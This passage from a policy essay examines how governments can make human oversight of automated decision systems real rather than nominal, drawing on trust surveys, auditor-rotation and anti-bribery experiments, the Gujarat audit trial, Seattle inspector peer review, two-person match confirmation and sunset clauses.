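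But agencies can build only so much trust by telling citizens that a project is trustworthy, as Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest stress in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and others in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support. People's existing views of government, AI and privacy were better predictors. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, studied companies' algorithms and found that notices and impact statements did not generally make decisions seem more legitimate.

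If the same is true of government, the written report that Green would require might improve an agency's systems without making the public more willing to accept them. An agency that mainly wants acceptance would then find a human reviewer more tempting than the report, because a reviewer reassures people more easily.

People may also trust the software too readily. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2018), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, ran experiments on forecasting political events and reoffending. People trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice, even when the researchers told them that humans were just as good at the task. Several features that worry scholars hardly affected people's preferences. An agency that provides only the safeguards the public asks for might therefore omit some necessary ones.

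The permit experiment comes closest to testing whether people care how thorough a review is. An administrator processed the application in every version, but the algorithm's share of the decision varied. When that share was 100%, the administrator did little more than approve the result. Respondents liked this only 4 points less than having an official make most of the visa decision.

A percentage of a decision is hard to picture, however. Researchers could learn more by telling some people that the official spends two minutes on each file and changes one result in 100, and others that the official spends 20 minutes and changes ten in 100. If both groups accepted the decision equally, an agency could reassure the public without a serious review.

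### Someone who has to answer

People may have good reasons to want a human reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't make decisions more accurate. Suppose two agencies each get 5% of refusals wrong. At one, a claimant can speak to a named official who must explain the refusal and can reopen the case, while at the other she gets only a computer-written letter. She has reason to prefer the first agency. The experiments on whether people and machines decide better together would not measure this difference.

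In-Mind lists several such reasons. People expect a human to consider their circumstances, explain the decision, listen to an objection and take responsibility if something goes wrong. These expectations are reasonable only if the official can meet them. A DWP employee cannot explain a model they do not know about, and a Nevada referee may have only five minutes to be persuaded.

Responsibility is the easiest of these to fake. The detective in Detroit could be punished for the false match, but he could not explain why his superiors chose the software. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, note that officials adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions. A reviewer who can say only that the system recommended refusing a claim has not explained the refusal to the claimant.

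An agency that wants only the trust it has earned could describe the review accurately in its letters. It could write "a computer recommended this refusal and an official approved it", if that is what happened, instead of "an official read your documents and decided". Claimants might be less willing to accept the refusal, but they would know that an appeal could be the first time anyone examines their case closely.

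### Imagined decisions and real ones

None of the respondents in these experiments stood to lose a benefit or a home, and few of those who chose between visa systems would ever need a British work visa. The visa respondents also saw a table comparing each system's accuracy, cost and appeal rights, whereas a real claimant usually gets a letter with none of this information. She cannot weigh human review against an error rate that the agency has not published, so human review may matter more to her than it did to the respondents.

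The results also depend on who answers and how they interpret the question. Waldman and Martin did not try to recruit a representative sample of Americans, and they let respondents decide what "legitimate" meant. The permit experiment and both German ones took place before ChatGPT's release, and many more people have used AI since then. Some may now trust it more, while others may trust it less after seeing it make mistakes.

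Real behaviour would be better evidence than survey answers. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants with a little money at stake chose the algorithm somewhat more often when they could adjust its advice, which suggests that human control also appeals to people outside surveys. An agency could go further by randomly varying how its letters describe the review, as long as every description was true, and counting how many people appealed.

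### A say for the people affected

If AI mainly takes away people's feeling of having a say, adding a caseworker at the end will not restore it. *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), by Anna Lenhart for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes involving "decision subjects", the people a system makes decisions about, before the government buys the system. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, would test including their representatives when agencies buy AI for important decisions. NIST, the federal standards institute, would involve them in writing technical standards.

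Lenhart's model is the Food and Drug Administration's Patient Representative Program, which recruits and trains patients to take part in overseeing drug development. They help decide how a trial should measure success and whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. The agency began to take patients' experience seriously after people with AIDS demanded a part in its decisions.

AI systems involve similar choices because, as Lenhart points out, they cannot always satisfy every measure of fairness. DWP's advances model looks unfair if UK and non-UK nationals should face the same chance of a check, but fair if a flag should be equally likely to end in refusal for both groups. Statistics cannot settle which measure matters more, and the people who wait for their money while staff check them have as good a claim to be heard as the people who built the model.

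Representatives could also notice practical faults that officials overlook. In Michigan, someone who had recently claimed unemployment benefits might have pointed out at the first meeting that many people would never see the fraud questionnaires.

Participation, like human review, can be a formality. Lenhart warns of "participation washing", in which an agency consults people for show and gives them no influence over the result. An agency could guard against this by publishing the representatives' objections and what it changed in response. Even representatives with influence could not speak for every claimant.

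The United States has held a long public debate over at least one important algorithm, the system that allocates donated kidneys. It replaced that system in December 2014 after more than a decade of debate and planning, according to Data & Society's *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild*. Few benefits agencies would wait that long for new software, but an agency could ask 20 former claimants to test a questionnaire in a week and learn how many of them never saw the questions.

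## Rotation, collective decision and ratification

A former claimant who sits on an agency's panel for years may start to see its problems the way its managers do. Johann Laux assumes that any overseer of an AI system may change in this way or lack the knowledge to do the job. He therefore wants to build distrust of overseers into the rules they work under, an idea he takes from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections, divide powers and let citizens sue the state because officials may abuse their position. These precautions give people better reason to trust officials.

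Laux draws six principles from this:

- *Justification*: the agency gives reasons for using the system and shows that its overseers can do what it asks of them.
- *Periodical mandates*: overseers serve for limited periods.
- *Collective decisions*: several people decide together.
- *Limited competence of institutions*: no single body holds all the legal powers, so others can check it.
- *Justiciability and accountability*: people can complain, appeal or go to court.
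- *Transparency*: outsiders can see how the oversight works.

Laux recommends rotation through periodical mandates mainly for outside auditors. Under the AI Act, a developer that needs an outside audit can choose the auditor, so an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Rotation removes that incentive, but Laux warns that it can reduce competence, because auditors need time to learn how to examine AI systems. He suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of skill. Collective decisions also guard against bad motives, and under good conditions they can improve judgment.

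### Breaking up a relationship

Officials and the people who bribe them have to trust each other, because no court will enforce their bargain. Rotation makes the bargain worth less if both expect to deal with strangers next time. It can also interrupt habits that have nothing to do with bribery. A new reviewer hasn't learned which pages colleagues skip, and a reviewer who expects a successor to read the same files has a reason to leave them in good order.

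Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, ran an experiment at the University of Bonn to test how rotation affects bribery, after the German government had decided to rotate federal staff in sensitive posts. Most of the 54 participants were students. In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer an "official" up to nine talers, the game's currency, and the official received three times that amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of the two players 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 and took three talers from each of the other 16 players. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned.

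An official who has taken the money loses six talers by returning the favour. A further bribe of six talers would bring her 18. Returning the favour therefore pays if she keeps the same partner and it raises the chance of that next bribe by more than a third, but it usually earns her nothing if her partner changes every round.

When Abbink reshuffled the pairs every round, the average bribe was 1.65 talers and 14% of decisions were manipulated, compared with 2.93 talers and 43% in an earlier experiment in which pairs stayed together. Officials turned down bribes about as often in both experiments, but with reshuffling, more of them took the money and then decided honestly.

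Real agencies can't supply a new official for every case, and their officials are not anonymous. Abbink also left out the costs of rotation, such as retraining. Later experiments broadly support Abbink's result. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that participants in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers than to regular partners. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Špalek, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating any bribe they took. Under rotation, just as many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer.

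Rotating only some of the people involved may achieve little. Shen, Betz and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, used a game in which a firm reports its own emissions, a verifier checks the report, and an official may spot-check both. Complete rotation made firms and verifiers more truthful, but incomplete rotation did not. Neither kind of rotation changed how the officials behaved.

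None of these games included software that advises the official. In an automated programme, the lasting relationship may be between the supplier and the managers who buy the model and set its threshold. Rotating caseworkers does not change that relationship, and every new caseworker uses the same model. New caseworkers may question outputs that their colleagues accept, or they may trust the software more because they have never seen it fail. An agency could test this by planting the same errors in the files of new and long-serving caseworkers.

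### What a newcomer has to learn

Regulators have required rotation in company auditing for decades. Some countries make the audit firm change, others only the partner in charge, and the EU requires both. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, reviewed 128 studies and found no clear answer on whether rotation improves audits. Until 2015, favourable and unfavourable results were roughly balanced. Favourable results have since become slightly more common, but they still depend on the country's rules, the type of rotation and the researchers' method. Few of the studies examined auditor independence, the main reason for requiring rotation.

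There is better evidence that a new audit firm looks at different things. European auditors must list the "key audit matters" they considered most significant in each audit. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, compared these lists from year to year, using 6,103 annual observations of companies in 29 countries. The topics changed considerably when a company switched audit firms, but only a little when a new partner from the same firm took over. One likely reason is that the new partner inherits the firm's standard methods and much of the existing audit team. The effect lasted only for the year of the change. Different topics aren't necessarily better, but the finding suggests that an agency that wants a fresh view of its software should bring in a new team rather than replace one member of the old one.

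Italy, which has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975, shows the drawbacks rotation can have. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*, Cameran found that new auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year, although they charged 16% less. Their later fees more than made up for the discount. Audited earnings figures were also of lower quality in the first three years after a rotation than later.

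Inexperience may be only part of the explanation. Italian auditors served three-year terms that a client could renew twice, and there is evidence that they became more cautious in the last term, when they could not be renewed again. If audits improved for this reason, a single long term without renewal would work better than several short ones. It would also give the auditor time to learn.

The length of the term matters just as much for caseworkers. If people need *L* months to learn the work and serve for *T* months, the share of them who are still learning at any time is

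*L* / *T*

If reviewers take six months to learn the job, one-year terms keep half of them in training. Five-year terms reduce that share to a tenth but give habits and loyalties five times as long to form.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and could keep the same audit firm for at most three years in a row. The rule required rotation, but the system was still largely corrupt. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent teams to repeat the measurements. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Plants were paying less for an audit than a proper one cost, so some auditors had probably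 not taken the measurements at all.

The researchers and the state regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random every year.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the real cost.
- Independent teams rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' visits, without warning.
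- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest. Many audit firms worked in both systems at once, and J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, reports that these firms were more accurate in the new one. Their terms of work therefore seem to have mattered more than their character or skill.

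Of the changes Duflo and colleagues tested, only the yearly reassignment was a form of rotation, and it also took away the plant's power to choose its next auditor. Under the old three-year limit, plants could replace one obliging auditor with another. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial is good evidence for the whole package but cannot show how much rotation or any other single change contributed. They do have weaker evidence that the bonuses for accuracy improved reporting further.

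More checking without different incentives had less effect. In a separate part of the project, retired staff of the regulator raised the number of official inspections from about two to about four per plant each year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the project's report to its funder, gives preliminary results in which inspectors cited more plants for violations but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty for the extra inspections to deter pollution.

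The WISeR pilot in Medicare has a similar conflict of interest, because each company earns more when it refuses treatment. To copy Gujarat's design, CMS would pay the companies a fixed fee, assign requests to them at random instead of giving each company a whole state, and have independent clinicians recheck a fifth of the decisions. Rotating the clinicians within each company would leave the conflict in place.

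### Two signatures on one match

The AI Act's two-person rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and these are the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

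Laux thinks the rule makes most sense as protection against a reviewer with bad motives. As a way to improve judgment he finds it weak, because two people can't outvote a mistaken colleague, and he would add a third. But two people who must both agree can still stop errors. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

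| Rule | False matches confirmed | Correct matches rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, who must both confirm | 4% | 9.8% |
| Three reviewers, who decide by majority | 10.4% | 0.7% |

A majority vote of three reviewers accepts fewer false matches and rejects fewer correct ones than a single reviewer. The pair accepts the fewest false matches, but rejects nearly twice as many correct ones as a single reviewer. If a false match means police arrest the wrong person, a government may reasonably prefer the pair.

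Both rules depend on reviewers making different mistakes. If the second reviewer copies the first in half of all cases, the pair confirms 12% of false matches instead of 4%. If both find the same two faces hard to tell apart, or both trust the software, the agency may pay a second salary and catch almost no additional false matches. The figures in the table therefore show the most that a second person could add, and an agency would have to plant false matches to learn how much its own pairs achieve.

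Discussion can make reviewers' mistakes less independent. Group members may catch what others overlooked, but they may also follow whoever speaks first. If two colleagues have already called a match convincing, a third with a mild doubt may keep quiet. Discussion can also leave a group with a more extreme view than most members held at the start. An agency can limit these effects by having members write down their own judgments before they talk. It also has to choose a decision rule, because requiring unanimity gives each member a veto, while majority voting lets the group overrule the only member who read the file properly.

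### Inspectors who compared notes

In Seattle, two health inspectors watched the same restaurant prepare Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether this broke the rules. Many officials who apply broad rules on their own differ like this, sometimes when the stakes are much higher. In *Does peer review work*, Ho describes two New York immigration judges, one of whom granted asylum in 6% of cases and the other in 91%, although the court had assigned cases without regard to their merits.

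Daniel Ho, who also worked on the study of veterans' appeals, tested a remedy with the health department of King County, which includes Seattle. Beginning in 2014, a randomly chosen half of the county's food inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading inspections but scored each restaurant independently, then discussed their differences. The department used the results to choose topics for weekly group meetings.

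The paired inspectors disagreed about 60% of the time, although they had seen the same kitchen. Across more than 28,000 inspections that staff carried out alone, those who had taken part in peer review found 17–19% more violations than those who had not. The increase came from inspectors who had previously cited few violations, so inspectors also became more consistent with each other.

Deliberation therefore changed decisions that the officials later made alone. Some of what they learned was practical. Ho reports that one experienced inspector used to ask delicatessen managers to take apart their meat slicers, because a machine that looks clean can hold bacteria inside, and that colleagues who accompanied him picked up the idea. Staff had feared that reviewing each other would cause resentment, but many found it useful, and the county made peer review permanent.

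The result does not prove that the inspectors became more accurate. They could have agreed on too strict an interpretation of the rules, and the number of violations they cite does not measure how many customers fall ill. The method also takes time, since each inspector gave up 16 days of working alone and attended weekly meetings.

Peer review has had less effect elsewhere. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a field experiment with scientific peer review at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Patent examiners searched the scientific literature more and approved fewer applications at the first attempt, but the effects were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier writers had expected. The quality review of veterans' appeals achieved even less, but it differed from the peer review in Seattle, where inspectors discussed their disagreements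 face to face and had no accuracy rate to protect.

A benefits agency could copy the Seattle trial fairly easily. Two employees would separately decide a sample of the requests that a model had flagged, then compare their reasons. Frequent disagreement would mean that the agency's override rate depends heavily on which employee opens the file. But unlike in the restaurant trial, two employees may agree because both followed the model's score, so some pairs should decide without seeing it.

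### Approving a rule instead of a case

Ratification comes earlier than any of this. A committee or legislature votes on the rule that the software will apply to everyone, such as the threshold above which a model flags a request. The public approval stage in Green's proposal is one version. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 requests for an advance are fraudulent, and that officials offer a committee three thresholds:

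| Threshold | Requests flagged | Frauds among them | Honest claimants delayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Middle | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Low | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |

In this invented example, the committee can choose among three thresholds. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds 40 more frauds and delays 260 more honest people, or 6.5 for each extra fraud found. Moving from the middle to the low threshold finds another 40 frauds, but delays 11.5 more honest people for each.

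Ratification by itself does not ensure that anybody has thought about the choice. A committee that has not studied the options has formal authority but not real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, and may approve whatever officials put in front of it. There is also less research on ratification than on rotation or peer review. No trial like those in Gujarat and Seattle has compared public programmes where a committee must approve the software with programmes where managers decide alone.

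### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a measure expire on a fixed date unless a legislature renews it. The best-known examples concern emergency powers. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date.

In the UK, the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020. All three votes renewed the powers. The first, in September 2020, passed by 330 to 24 after about 90 minutes of debate, and MPs could only accept or reject the powers as a whole.

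Two laws are too few to estimate a general renewal rate, and lawmakers may treat a fraud model very differently from a pandemic. A renewal rate is also as hard to interpret as an override rate, because officials may drop measures that lawmakers would vote down.

Expiry dates can still change what a law contains. The remaining PATRIOT Act provisions lapsed in June 2015, and Congress restored them a day later in a law that also ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The deadline had given critics bargaining power. The provisions lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on another renewal.

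The WISeR pilot, by contrast, continues unless someone stops it, so the Senate kept it running by declining to take up a repeal. If the pilot had needed renewal every year, its supporters would have had to win a vote in both chambers.

### When software drafts the rules

Some governments now use AI to write rules. The American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department had already used it for a still-unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel reportedly told staff that they did not need perfect rules, only ones that were "good enough".

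If drafting takes almost no effort, the work shifts to the people who approve the drafts. Suppose a department's lawyers have 400 hours a month to examine new rules. They can spend 200 hours on each draft if they receive two a month, but only 20 if they receive 20. The department would still have to publish most proposed regulations for comment, but the public and the courts would face the same increase in drafts.

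In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a broader plan in which a new cabinet office would use AI to help draft laws and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Speed is less of a risk where another body can block a bill. The Emirates' Federal National Council can discuss bills and propose changes but cannot block them.

Albania went furthest, at least in name, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement in September 2025 and promised tenders free of corruption. Companies could still bribe the people who write the criteria for each tender, choose what data the system receives and maintain it, even though they cannot pay the software to return a favour, as Abbink's firms paid their officials. The decree on Diella made Rama responsible for creating and running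 it. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, whom anti-corruption prosecutors suspected of rigging tenders. The allegations concerned the agency's staff, not decisions by Diella, but they are a reason to apply rotation and outside audits to the people who control such a system.

### What a committee needs in order to refuse

A committee that can only accept or reject a finished system will usually accept it, because rejecting it would waste months of work. The committee needs a set of options with their likely effects, as in the table of thresholds, including the option of not using the software. Officials should have to present these options before they sign a contract with a supplier, because changing to another option afterwards means paying to cancel the contract.

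The committee also needs staff who do not report to the department. If only the department has the data, it can steer the vote by offering one sensible threshold and two absurd ones. A single analyst with access to the test results could work out what happens at other thresholds, and check whether a different error measure would change the ranking or whether the supplier has altered the model since the last vote.

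It is easy to promise reviewers time and then take it away. MPs had 90 minutes to consider dozens of powers under the Coronavirus Act. A committee could require the full file a month before any vote and refuse to vote if the file arrives late, but this works only if the measure does not continue in the meantime.

Members who are divided, busy or afraid of blame often do nothing, which keeps a model running if it continues until somebody stops it. If the model lapses unless a majority renews it, the department has to persuade most members and so has a reason to answer their questions before the deadline.

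However, the agency needs some way to carry on after a lapse. If DWP's advances model expired and no other process was ready, the department would have to pay every request unchecked, leave claimants without money, or have staff examine every request. Few committees would accept any of these, so most would renew a model even if they distrusted it. To make refusal possible, DWP would need to have a simpler set of checks, and enough trained staff to run them, ready before the committee's first vote.
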